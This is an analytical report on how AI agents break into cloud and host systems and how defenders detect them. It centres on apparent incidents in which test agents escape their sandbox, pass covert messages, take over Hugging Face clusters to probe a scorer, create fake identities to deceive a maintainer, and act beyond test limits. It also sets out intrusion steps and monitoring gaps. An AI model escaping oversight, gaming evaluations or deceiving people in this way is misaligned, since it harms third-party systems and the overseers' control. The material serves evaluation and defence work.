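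Evaluators should test the same model on both versions of each task, with the same agent program, tools, budget and amount of help. They should report the success rate and cost per attempt, rather than whether at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. The test would also need to be much bigger than the existing ones. Suppose an agent's true success rates are 70% on cloud tasks and 50% on exploitation tasks, quite a large difference. With separate, unpaired tasks, evaluators would need about 90 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Pairing the tasks should reduce that number, but probably not to 20.

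Someone would also have to check how the agent succeeded. In the study by Wiz and Irregular, one agent gave up on its target, found an open connection to a database that the evaluators used to manage the test, and copied the answer from there. The agent exploited that misconfiguration skillfully, but the result would have been scored as a successful exploit of the web flaw the task was meant to test.

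Finally, the cloud tasks should run on a real provider's control plane, or on an emulator that enforces every layer of policy and returns the same errors when it denies a request.

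## What AI-run intrusions have relied on

Without a matched test, the next best evidence is what agents have used in real break-ins. Each stage of a break-in, from first entry to escalation and spread, can rely on a software flaw, a misconfiguration or a valid credential. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's agents needed software flaws to get into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They then spread mainly by using credentials and permissions that the company's systems accepted.

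Some steps belong to two of these categories. For example, an intruder can obtain a valid credential through a misconfigured role, as happened at Capital One.

### How OpenAI's agents got out of a test

In July 2026, agents running OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's internal systems during a test of their hacking skills, though nobody had asked them to. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI ran both models without the safeguards it applies to its public products, to measure their full abilities.

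The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must write an exploit that retrieves a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some may be impossible because the vulnerability doesn't allow the required exploit. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident came from those 198.

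The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated machines with no direct internet access. They could install software through Artifactory, a package proxy that downloaded programs from the internet for them. OpenAI hosted the proxy, and many sandboxes shared one login to it. In May, agents in earlier training runs began using that login to leave notes for one another in Artifactory. They also used a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw to make the proxy fetch outside addresses.

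On June 26, agents found a previously unknown flaw in how Artifactory renewed login tokens and used it to become administrators. Their activity crashed Artifactory on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared login, blocked the flaw and resumed the tests on July 7. The next day, agents exploited a different unknown flaw to reach the internet through Artifactory again. They also found a way to leave messages there without a login.

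This first exploit is weak evidence of which kind of attack the agents found easier. Until they got out, they couldn't search the internet for leaked credentials or log in to anyone's cloud account, whereas a criminal would start with an internet connection.

METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents already knew how to generate the flags, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than steal the answers.

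The agents may have been stuck on tasks that no one could solve, and they exploited several unknown flaws along the way, so they did not necessarily turn to something easier because they found exploitation too hard. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, later released a version whose notes list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI staff, according to Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*.

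### Leaked tokens and two flaws in dataset processing

Once on the internet, the agents needed a base. On July 9 they found CyberGym, an exploit-testing site that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online. The site compiled and ran code that visitors submitted, without requiring a login. The agents took full control of the container it ran in, though not of Modal's own platform. In a public archive, they also found a leaked login for an account on a storage service, and they used that account to store tools and stolen data.

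The next day, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. All the tokens allowed publishing on the site, but they belonged to ordinary users. To reach Hugging Face's internal systems, the agents still needed a flaw in the software that processes uploaded datasets.

The intruders first tried a method similar to the one used against Capital One. Hatagale writes in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that they uploaded a dataset that directed a server to the metadata service. The server rejected the request because the service's address wasn't on its list of permitted addresses. Hatagale works for SecureLayer7, which sells security testing, but his account follows Hugging Face's own published timeline.

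The agents then uploaded a dataset in a format that lets a file point to data stored elsewhere on the disk. When a Hugging Face server opened the dataset to display its first rows, it read its own private files and returned their contents as if they were part of the dataset. One contained production credentials. The list of permitted addresses didn't block this because the server was reading a local file rather than a web address. The attack worked at 04:38 UTC on July 11, and 26 minutes later the credentials were on the agents' message board.

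The second flaw was a template injection. Some programs fill in a template, such as a letter with a blank for the recipient's name, by running small instructions inside it. Hugging Face's software treated a field in a dataset's configuration as a template, though it should have contained only a number, so the server would run instructions that an agent put there. Agents first ran their own commands on a server this way about eleven and a half hours after the first file read. They eventually did so on 41 of the workers, the servers that process datasets.

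Early accounts disagreed about the first flaw the agents used. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) described two ways of running code, but the later accounts agree that the first flaw only exposed files.

Neither flaw involved memory corruption. The agents also found a way to make a worker return a small part of its memory, but they didn't need it to take over the workers. They got in by editing structured files, uploading them and reading the response, which is much closer to using a cloud interface than to overwriting memory on a remote server. This is good evidence that agents can find unknown flaws in a real company's systems, but weaker evidence that they could have got in through the most technical kind of network exploitation.

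### From one worker to several clusters

Hugging Face runs its workers on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a cluster of machines. Kubernetes has its own accounts and permissions and accepts documented API calls, so controlling a cluster is much like controlling a cloud account.

From a compromised worker, the agents could reach the metadata service that they had failed to reach from outside. It gave them the temporary credentials of the machine the worker ran on. These didn't automatically give access to the rest of the cluster. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent that obtained such credentials could look up its own machine and pod, but Kubernetes denied its requests for wider lists and for stored secrets.

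Agents running the research model got further. According to Hatagale, they used the machine's identity to request tokens for a storage driver, a program that connects pods to their disks. Hugging Face had allowed the driver to create pods anywhere in the cluster, and no rule prevented a new pod from having full access to the machine it ran on. The agents created a pod with that access and took over the machine.

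The agents then read a stored secret that contained 136 keys. One gave access to Hugging Face's private network, and another belonged to a service that manages access to the clusters. Hugging Face had used this second key for several clusters and given it full administrator rights, so the agents gained control of two clusters within one second. OpenAI says that in under 13 hours the agents went from running code in one pod to having administrator or machine-level access in multiple clusters.

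The agents also stole a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, so they could create tokens that its systems would accept instead of stealing one for each account. They used a forged token to download a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account. They used the network key to connect their base on Modal to Hugging Face's private network, which got them past restrictions on its source code. They downloaded four private code repositories and proposed a change to one. The proposed change made Hugging Face's automatic build system run some of their code, but nobody merged it into the product.

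trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* argues that after the agents first ran code, nearly every step relied on credentials the environment was built to accept or permissions it had already granted. That fits the move from one worker to several clusters, which resembled the later stages of the Zealot test. But the agents also kept using the template flaw to take over more workers and collect more credentials from them.

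The agents needed both kinds of attack. The leaked user tokens alone would have let them publish datasets but not enter the company's systems. The two flaws would have exposed the workers and their files, but without reusable credentials and overly broad permissions, the agents would have needed new exploits to get much further.

Credentials were also easy for the many agents to share. A token is a short piece of text, so one agent can post it and another can use it immediately. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent took a token from the message board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. Agents shared exploits too, but another agent had to reproduce the template exploit before it could run code on a different worker.

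### Failed actions and permissions that held

The record of the attack is unusually complete. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* reconstructs 17,613 actions between July 9 and 13 and sorts them into about 6,280 groups. According to breached.company, Hugging Face recovered logs that the agents had left on their base at Modal. The busiest day was July 11, with 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The agents entered the workers and began moving through the clusters that day.

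Most actions achieved nothing, and only 56, or 0.3%, copied data out. The agents could tolerate such a low success rate because each failure set them back little and hundreds of agents were working at once. But the figure doesn't show which types of step failed most. It could come from agents that often failed to exploit software and rarely failed to use credentials, or from agents with the opposite pattern. A count of failures for each type of step would be much more useful.

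Hatagale reports that IAM denied every real change the agents tried to make through the cloud provider. Network restrictions also kept them out of the main production database. Their destructive cloud calls were all dry runs, which check whether an action would be allowed without carrying it out. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

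The same agents took over Kubernetes clusters but couldn't change much in the cloud account. The most likely reason is that Hugging Face had set permissions more strictly in the account than in the clusters. This supports the sceptics' view that a well-configured account can stop a strong agent. But a single excessive permission in a storage driver made the clusters vulnerable, and many companies make similar mistakes.

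### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found out

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate real signs of trouble from routine alerts, connected several signals and recognised the attack. But Hatagale says the system didn't rate the alert as urgent enough to page the staff on call, which delayed the response. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes, including at weekends.

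When its investigators used commercial AI models to examine the logs, the models refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack code. The investigators switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours rather than days. Their first search for stolen secrets found only a few, but they found about four times as many after GLM-5.2 worked out how the agents had encoded their data.

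OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to agents scanning the internal network, but the on-call team decided the test didn't need to stop. Staff investigating the July crash found that someone had gained administrator access to Artifactory, but the leaders of the response didn't understand what the messages meant.

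When Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, OpenAI didn't know that its own agents were responsible. The next day it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert about unusual identity-related API calls led OpenAI to stop the tests. Staff then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled credentials after the attack, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

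OpenAI says that a system it now uses to read its models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. A company under attack from someone else's agent cannot read that agent's reasoning, so Hugging Face had to recognise the attack from its effects.

### Attacks on OpenAI's own network

The alert on July 19 came from agents attacking OpenAI's own research network. In one attack, according to OpenAI's account quoted by Willison, agents broke into Artifactory through another unknown flaw. They noticed that its host machine ran a version of Linux with a recently published flaw, downloaded an exploit, and adapted it to gain full control of the machine. They then obtained credentials from the metadata service, exploited service accounts with too many permissions, and became administrators of a cluster.

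In a separate test run on July 19, agents running a different unreleased model found a signing key in Artifactory and used it to create an administrator login. Earlier agents had stolen the key through a software flaw and left it there, so the new agents didn't need to exploit the flaw themselves. The same day, agents used cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI stores them.

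Agents seem to have used whatever was available. At Hugging Face, they used software flaws to get in and permissions to gain greater access. At OpenAI, one group used a software flaw to take over the underlying machine, and another used a forged login to gain administrator rights in Artifactory.

On the afternoon of July 19, an agent also solved one of the ExploitGym challenges as intended, by writing a memory-corruption exploit. It captured the flag three minutes before OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests.

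### Two more tests that reached real targets

In August 2026, AISI and OpenAI disclosed further incidents in which agents went beyond the intended limits of a hacking test. AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download tools while attacking two cyber ranges. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

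GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. The token was for GitHub, a site where developers share code. OpenAI (2026) explains that the model was trying to find out whether a machine in the range was checking GitHub or a similar service for updates. The model also made a server containing exploits reachable from the internet, but the set-up didn't work. The token was a valid credential, but it didn't get the model into its target machine.

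The most serious attempt relied mainly on deceiving a person. An agent running Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project, then created fake identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. If the attempt had succeeded, the agent would have got its code into other people's systems without exploiting a flaw or using a stolen password. Comparing cloud scores with exploitation scores would not measure this ability to deceive people, and neither would a cyber range without people in it.

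AISI noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to treat going out of bounds as the only way to solve the task. Ten runs from one badly specified exercise are too few to estimate how often agents would go out of bounds elsewhere.

The other incident happened during tests by Irregular, which told the models they had no internet access. A misconfigured test environment gave them access anyway, and the made-up name of a target happened to match a real website's address. A model broke into the real site through a basic security flaw, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular found no effects beyond that site's own data.

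### Attacks reported by security companies

Sysdig, which sells cloud-security software, has reported attacks in which it believes an AI agent did much of the work. In one, the intruder exploited a flaw in a notebook server, which lets users write and run code in a web browser, and then reached stored secrets and a database. In another, the intruder used exposed keys to gain administrator rights.

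A summary on Plushcap describes another Sysdig case, from May 29, 2026, in which the agent entered through a flaw in the notebook program marimo. The agent then found an exposed connection to Docker, the software that managed the machine's containers, and used it to escape its own container. Finally, it reused Kubernetes credentials to take over the cluster.

The incidents with the clearest descriptions compare as follows:

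| Incident | First entry | Escalation | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Valid user tokens, then software flaws | Misconfigured permissions and temporary credentials | Mostly valid credentials |
| OpenAI's network, attack using the Linux flaw | Software flaw | Known software flaw and misconfigured permissions | Valid credentials |
| Website in Irregular's test | Software flaw | Valid credentials | None found |
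| Sysdig, May 29 | Known software flaw | Misconfigured Docker connection | Valid credentials |

All four intrusions began with a software flaw or needed one to enter the target's systems, and all four later used credentials. The separate run at OpenAI is an exception because it began with a forged login. The pattern suggests that a test of exploitation alone would leave out much of what agents do after getting in. It doesn't show that agents are especially good at identity attacks, since human intruders often work in the same order.

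Amazon's decoy, from December 2026, recorded 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, or about one every eight seconds. This is better evidence of agents' speed than of which attacks they prefer, because a decoy's owner decides what weaknesses an intruder can find there.

### Why the published cases may be misleading

Security companies see only some of the intrusions that occur. In an invented example, agents carry out 100 intrusions in cloud accounts and 100 on office networks, and a cloud-security company detects 40 of the first group and 5 of the second. Cloud attacks would make up 89% of its cases, but only half of the intrusions. Incident-response companies have a different bias, because clients usually call them after noticing that something is wrong. This applies to Sygnia's report of a 72-hour intrusion and Arctic Wolf's report of the AntiFox cases.

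It is also hard to tell whether an intruder used AI. In the evaluation incidents, the testers had records of the models' actions, but someone investigating a criminal attack usually has to infer the use of AI from the commands and their timing. An ordinary script could make 94 cloud calls in 12.7 minutes, so speed by itself proves little. Adaptation to unexpected errors is better evidence, but a skilled person can adapt too. Investigators may find AI easier to recognise in the cloud, because the logs there are easier to follow.

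The Hugging Face case avoids most of these problems, but the attack was very unusual. OpenAI's agents had large computing budgets and spent days trying to cheat on a test. Few criminals could run 700 such agents at once. METR also warns that its evidence left out a small fraction of the activity and that it relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the transcripts.

The victims' defences differed as well. Hugging Face's clusters had a shared administrator credential and no rule against dangerous pods. With separate credentials and stricter rules, the same agents might have got no further than the workers, and the case would have looked like evidence that agents exploit software well but struggle with permissions. If Hugging Face had instead fixed only the two flaws in its dataset software, the agents might never have reached the credentials.

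## Do defenders notice agents that use valid credentials?

Hugging Face's monitoring system detected the attack by OpenAI's agents, but the alert didn't page the staff on call, and the company evidently responded too slowly. Akamai, which sells internet security services, says the intrusion lasted two and a half days.

Unit 42 thinks that valid credentials make an intruder harder to detect, while sceptics point out that cloud providers log API calls in one place. Both can be right, because central logs give a company a record of the intruder's activity, but valid credentials make the suspicious calls in it harder to pick out. To stop the intruder, the company must spot those calls and have a person or program cut off access before the damage is done, and neither the logs nor the credentials determine how quickly that response comes.

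To stop an intrusion, a company must log it, flag it and respond in time, so the chance of stopping it is the product of the chances of success at each stage. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company's logs capture 95% of intrusions, its monitoring flags 60% of those, and its staff respond in time to 20% of the flagged ones. The company stops about 11% of intrusions (0.95 × 0.6 × 0.2). Good logs can't make up for the slow response. Perfect logs would raise the share stopped only to 12%, but responding in time to 60% of the flagged intrusions would raise it to 34%.

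### What AISI's monitoring flagged

AISI also checked whether its monitoring detected the agents attacking the copy of its research platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system, which scans the cloud environment and has a small sensor on each machine, flagged some of the more aggressive behaviour. This included repeated attempts to assume other identities' credentials and unexpected network traffic.

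Both systems monitored the same platform, so the difference came from what data they collected and how they interpreted it. The result supports Unit 42's argument where monitoring is basic, but it also shows that an agent with an ordinary user's access can stand out to a better system.

But the agents stood out because of their repetition and odd traffic. An agent that already knew the route might have made far fewer suspicious calls. AISI doesn't say whether the advanced system flagged any of the five steps that led to other users' data, or how soon its alerts arrived. The system also relied partly on sensors on the machines, so its success doesn't show that cloud logs alone would have been enough. The exercise couldn't measure how defenders would respond to the alerts, because the staff were running the attack themselves.

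### Fast intruders in AWS accounts

Criminals have also used CyberStrikeAI, an AI platform for penetration testing, against AWS customers. *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds*, by Elastic Security Labs, the research group of a security software company, uses CloudTrail logs to reconstruct an intrusion that involved eight identities in four accounts over 16 days.

The burst of calls in the title averages about 400 a second. A language model can't compose a new call every 2.5 milliseconds, so a script or tool must have sent them, even if an agent started it.

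CloudTrail recorded the intrusion in some detail, but the intruders were active for 16 days. Unless they kept moving on to new victims, either nobody noticed them at first or the response didn't get rid of them. Elastic built two new detections from the case, which suggests that earlier rules left a gap.

Bursts of calls are fairly easy to find in a log but hard to interpret. Elastic's *AWS Discovery API Calls via CLI from a Single Resource* describes a standard rule that flags bursts of calls one identity makes to find out what an account contains. Companies' own inventory scripts, deployment tools and security scanners also make such bursts. Elastic gives the rule's alerts a low severity and runs it every few minutes, so it can flag a burst lasting milliseconds only after the burst has ended.

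If legitimate programs set off such a rule 40 times a day and an intruder sets it off once a year, only about one alert in 14,600 comes from an intruder. Spending five minutes on each alert to check whether the identity belonged to a known program would take an analyst more than three hours a day. Most companies would probably give these alerts low priority. Cutting off access automatically would be risky because it would mostly block the company's own tools.

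Some intruders also finish before anyone could check. In a case that Sysdig investigated, intruders who appeared to be using AI took credentials from a public storage bucket, used them to gain full administrator rights in an AWS account in under ten minutes, and compromised 19 identities, as Underhill reported in *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes* (2026). According to Sysdig, the stolen credentials belonged to a user with read-only access, which let the intruders explore many services with calls that the user was allowed to make. *AWS Compromised by AI Agents in Minutes*, from another security vendor, Vectra AI, notes that to AWS, a valid identity had simply logged in.

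The intruders did leave signs, though. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* reports that their script tried to connect to AWS accounts using made-up account numbers, a mistake language models often make when they lack the real information. None of the company's own programs would have had a reason to do that. Somebody evidently stopped the intruders before they could run up the bill for a powerful machine, which would have cost more than £18,000 a month, but by then they had already become administrators.

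Blocked calls can also give defenders a false sense of security. eSecurity Planet's *AntiFox-Linked AWS Attacks Access Secrets Despite Blocked API Calls* (2026) describes intruders who reached production secrets even though AWS had blocked some of their calls. The intruders are not known to have used AI. Gaps in the CloudTrail record made the attacks harder to detect. Even a full record takes skill to read, and AWS publishes a guide to the parts of a log entry that matter to investigators.

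### The attack on Perplexity

In the autumn of 2026, an agent spent two weeks trying to get cloud credentials from Perplexity, an AI search company, and failed. The attacker wanted to use Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that sells access to AI models from several developers. *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026) summarises Perplexity's account of the attack, published in December.

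The agent ran on Cairn, an open-source framework for penetration testing. An operator sets a goal, and Cairn stores its agents' findings as "facts" and uses them to assign further tasks. In one campaign, a single agent created 276 follow-up tasks over 19.5 hours and ran up to 14 of them at once. Cairn's agents marked 37 lines of attack as dead ends, but agents working on later tasks returned to 19 of them for new ideas.

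*Autonomous AI Agent Spent Two Weeks Attacking Perplexity to Steal Cloud Credentials* (Faisal, 2026) describes a campaign that began with a few disposable accounts and light probing between October 24 and 28. On November 2, the agent switched to large sweeps, the biggest of which sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Perplexity's own agent platform flagged the surge in the company's application logs and alerted the security team. The probing stopped by November 8.

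Perplexity therefore recognised the attack nine days after it began, on the day it became very noisy. This is more encouraging for companies facing noisy agents than for those facing patient ones.

The controls that protected Perplexity didn't depend on anyone detecting the agent. The agent tried to use SSRF to reach the metadata service, much as Paige Thompson had at Capital One, but Perplexity's servers checked the addresses they were asked to fetch and refused the request. The agent also guessed at the names of secret files in Perplexity's storage. CloudTrail recorded 3,681 failed lookups over 14 hours, and the agent opened no private files.

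The failed lookups also show that Perplexity had better records than AWS provides by default. They were also a strong signal. If each one had even a 0.03% chance of prompting a response that ended the attack, the agent would have had only a one-in-three chance of lasting through all 3,681.

At Perplexity, the agent had no stolen credential, only accounts it had created for itself. It had to guess, and it set off alarms and got nothing. It got much further at another company, where it found a working access token that someone had deleted from a code repository but was still in its history. Markovic reports that the agent used the token to take administrator control of a customer's workspace.

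Perplexity learned of this because the attacker had left thousands of files exposed on a server. It warned that company and a second victim on November 4, while the attacks were continuing. Perplexity didn't name the companies, so outsiders can't check whether they had already noticed. Its evidence comes from the agent's own notes. As Faisal points out, the notes could be exaggerated, and neither intrusion produced credentials that worked with the AI models the attacker wanted. Still, Capital One also learned of its breach from an outsider, and in both cases the thief had working credentials.

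### A takeover that reportedly raised no alert

In June 2026, the security vendor Skyhawk said that its AI attack tool had taken over an unnamed company's entire AWS organisation in seconds, starting from a role with few permissions. According to Skyhawk, the company had followed good security practice, and the attack exploited no misconfiguration and raised no alert. These claims come from Skyhawk's test of its own product, and Expert Insights' *Agentic AI Red Team Takes Control of AWS in Seconds* (2026) notes that nobody could verify them independently.

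Skyhawk's claim that nothing was misconfigured is true only in the narrow sense that each permission was intentional by itself. The company that granted them almost certainly did not intend the combination to let a minor role take control of everything. Shevrin and Margalit's model checker could already search for such attacks without a language model.

The missing alert is plausible, since AISI's basic system also missed everything its agent did, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the company's monitoring. CloudTrail entries are usually delayed, so an alert based on them couldn't have arrived before the attack ended, seconds after it began. It would be more useful to know whether an alert arrived in the next hour, and whether anyone could still have taken the account back.

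### How much warning a canary gives

Tracebit, which sells canary credentials, tested how much warning they give defenders. It ran ten leading models in a live AWS environment, and they took what Tracebit calls a critical action after 14 minutes on average, according to SecurityBrief UK. The canaries gave about eight minutes' warning, so the typical agent must have touched one after about six minutes.

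An agent on Amazon's decoy server reacted even faster. It tested the decoy's cloud credentials within ten seconds and later carried out 94 actions there (Faisal, *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, 2026). An intruder this quick gives itself away early if the credentials are decoys, but it will also move quickly with real ones.

Eight minutes is long enough for a program to respond but short for a person. Suppose warning times are spread evenly between 0 and 16 minutes, which averages eight. A team that needs 12 minutes to read the alert and cancel the stolen credential would stop 25% of attacks, a team that needs 4 minutes would stop 75%, and a program that acts in 30 seconds would stop 97%. Any delay in delivering the alert shortens this warning, unless Tracebit has already subtracted it. Because canaries cause few false alarms, a company can let a program cut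 off access automatically with much less risk than if a burst of ordinary calls triggered the cutoff.

Tracebit has also tried to use decoys to stop the agent, by putting a short text in a fake secret to trigger the model's safeguards and make it refuse to continue. In 152 runs with five models, this reduced complete account takeovers from 36% to 1%, according to Tracebit's *Context bombs*. Claude Opus 4.8 gained administrator access in 93% of runs without the text and in none with it. This defence works only if the attacker's model still has its safeguards. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its public products.

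### Slowing agents down

A larger Tracebit study, *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), tested nine traps designed to mislead agents or waste their time. It reports 773 runs with seven models in a controlled AWS environment. Each agent started with a low-privilege identity and had two hours to reach any of nine objectives, which involved getting protected data, running code or gaining greater permissions. Tracebit tested the traps one at a time and all together, with about ten runs per model for each set-up.

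The runs without the new traps still had ordinary canaries in the environment, and agents reached at least one objective in 70 of those 71 runs. Nobody was there to respond to alerts, so these runs show what happens when a company plants canaries and ignores them. Tracebit doesn't report how often or how early the agents touched the canaries, which would have been better evidence about detection.

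With all nine traps, agents reached an objective in only 13 of 70 runs:

| Model | Runs with ordinary canaries only | Runs with all nine traps as well |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Astra | All succeeded | 8 of 10 succeeded |
| Anthropic's Opus | All succeeded | 3 of 10 succeeded |
| GLM 5.3 | All succeeded | 2 of 10 succeeded |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek, combined | 39 of 40 succeeded | 0 of 40 succeeded |

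One of the most effective traps was a fake penetration-testing report that described the real targets as canaries. With this trap alone, successful runs by the four models in the bottom row fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Some agents treated the report as genuine and stopped early without attacking the real weaknesses.

Other traps only delayed the agent. GLM 5.3 spent time trying to crack files protected by several stages of encryption, which raised its average time to a first objective from 4 minutes to 31. It still reached an objective in all ten runs. The extra 27 minutes don't help much if nobody responds. But a security team that needs 15 minutes to cancel a credential would usually be too late without the trap, and the delay would usually give it enough time.

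The combined traps delayed the other models too. Within five minutes, agents had reached an objective in 41 of the 71 runs with ordinary canaries and in none of the 70 with every trap. Astra's average run time rose from 9 minutes to 81, and its average model fees rose from $5.55 to $21.77. The extra $16 per run wouldn't matter to a well-funded attacker but might to one trying thousands of accounts.

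These results come from a vendor testing its own techniques in an environment it built. The traps may also become less effective over time. Astra was much harder to fool than the other models, and Tracebit says it has generally found more capable models harder to deceive. Tracebit also expects its research to end up in models' training data before long.

### Would the same agents be easier to notice on hosts?

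Intruders can move just as fast on ordinary servers. In December 2026, Microsoft described an intrusion at an internet service provider and linked it to CyberStrikeAI, the platform in Elastic's AWS case. The intruders were reading subscriber records within seven minutes and had spread to three more servers within 13, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026). Microsoft says AI assisted with parts of the work and doesn't call the intrusion fully autonomous. It found similar behavior in seven other intrusions, including at a government body and a national rail operator.

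The intruders also relied on valid credentials. They ran commands through a web application on one of the provider's servers, found the application's database login, and used the application's code to request the subscriber records, so the database received queries from its usual program with its usual login. Capital One had much the same problem when Thompson used the firewall's role. A company that moved its systems out of the cloud would still have to distinguish a legitimate program from an intruder using that program's credentials.

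Defenders do have some extra chances to detect intruders on hosts. To spread to the other three servers, the intruders had to put new files on them and run those files, which a sensor on the server can detect. Someone who uses a stolen role to copy files out of cloud storage doesn't need to install anything on the victim's machines.

Defenders can also block some software exploits as they happen. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* argues that AI hasn't changed what exploitation looks like, so established defences still work well, including blocking the techniques that exploits rely on instead of rushing to patch each flaw. Many memory-corruption exploits, for example, have to make a program run instructions from an unusual place, and security software can stop that without knowing which flaw the intruder used. Sophos sells this kind of protection, but its argument is sound within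 its scope.

A permitted API call doesn't use an unusual technique that defences could block. The company can stop the call only if it has already worked out which permissions each program needs. An agent that has to exploit memory corruption may therefore face an automatic defence that an agent with a valid credential doesn't. The valid credential is less of an advantage when compared with flaws like the two at Hugging Face, which didn't involve memory corruption.

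AISI and Tracebit tested detection only in the cloud, so their results can't show whether the same agents would have set off more alarms on an office network. But a company can leave a canary key, the best warning of a stolen credential, on an office server as easily as in a cloud account.

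## Do host-centric cyber ranges understate AI intrusion capability?

Evaluators use range scores to judge what an agent could do to a real organisation. A range with no cloud may make the agent look weaker than it is because it can't use its cloud skills there, but a range with no defenders also makes it look stronger because nobody tries to stop it. Whether host-centric ranges understate AI capability depends on which effect is larger and on what the evaluators want to learn from the score.

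### What ranges contain and leave out

AISI describes its ranges as simulated networks of hosts, services and vulnerabilities, which experts arrange into a sequence of attack steps. One range, The Last Ones, spreads its hosts over four subnets, or separate sections of the network, and has no active defenders or security tools. AISI also does not penalize agents for actions that would set off an alert. It says these omissions make its ranges easier than real targets.

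AISI's summaries mention no cloud control plane, but its ranges do test some identity attacks. According to OpenAI, AISI builds the ranges around weaknesses common in real systems, including misconfigurations and reused credentials as well as unpatched software. The ranges therefore measure some of an agent's skill at misusing accounts.

The way AISI builds its ranges helps explain the emphasis on hosts. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) said that AISI rejected a group of containers because they would make it hard to include Windows machines or realistic monitoring. AISI instead chose to run virtual machines on physical servers, which gave it close control over each machine and the connections between them. This setup imitates an office network well, but the control planes of the big public clouds run on the providers' own systems, so evaluators can't simply install one next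 to the Windows machines.

Ghanem also said he would probably want to check first whether agents can avoid monitoring. The ranges AISI reported on in 2026 still had no defensive tools.

AISI credits the security company SpecterOps with helping to design and build its ranges. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises enterprise-scale networks with known routes to the goal, and offers to compare models with human completion rates. It mentions cloud attacks only when describing separate training exercises for security teams, though customers can order custom scenarios. SpecterOps also says that current models struggle with the long attacks its ranges require, but that claim looks dated now that several models have completed The Last Ones.

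Other ranges include more of what AISI's leave out:

| Range | Cloud and identity content | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's ranges | Reused credentials and misconfigurations | None |
| OpenAI's 15 scenarios | Two that mention the cloud, one that names Active Directory | One that temporarily locks out a noisy agent |
| Liu and colleagues' eight networks | Credential reuse, with internal wikis and systems for building software | Decoys, antivirus software or a simulated operator on some networks |
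| Irregular's long scenarios | Active Directory and company login pages | Monitoring that responds to the attacker |

At least five of OpenAI's scenarios involve stolen credentials or valid accounts, so the set tests identity attacks much more than cloud attacks. The scenarios in Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* also include simulated employees the agent can try to deceive, and some scenarios require the agent to find login details in a recorded meeting.

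Cyber ranges are host-centric to varying degrees, and a range that runs on cloud software can still be host-centric. MHBench, a set of test networks, runs on OpenStack, free software for operating a private cloud, but the agent scores by capturing flags from the machines.

### When leaving out the cloud lowers the score

A range score is an average of the agent's success rates on different types of attack, weighted by how much of the range each type makes up. To estimate how the agent would do in the world, we would use the same success rates but weight them by how common each type is in real intrusions. With only two types, host and cloud, the difference comes to:

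real success − range score = (*v* − *w*) × (*c* − *h*)

Here *v* is the cloud's share of real attacks, *w* is its share of attacks in the range, and *c* and *h* are the agent's success rates on cloud and host attacks. If the range underrepresents cloud attacks, it understates the agent's capability only if the agent succeeds more often on cloud attacks than on host attacks. If the agent succeeds equally often on both, the mix makes no difference.

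Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of host attacks and 70% of cloud attacks, and real attacks are split evenly between the two. Its overall success rate would be 55%, but it would score only 40% on a host-only range. If two of every 15 scenarios involved the cloud, as in OpenAI's set, it would score 44%.

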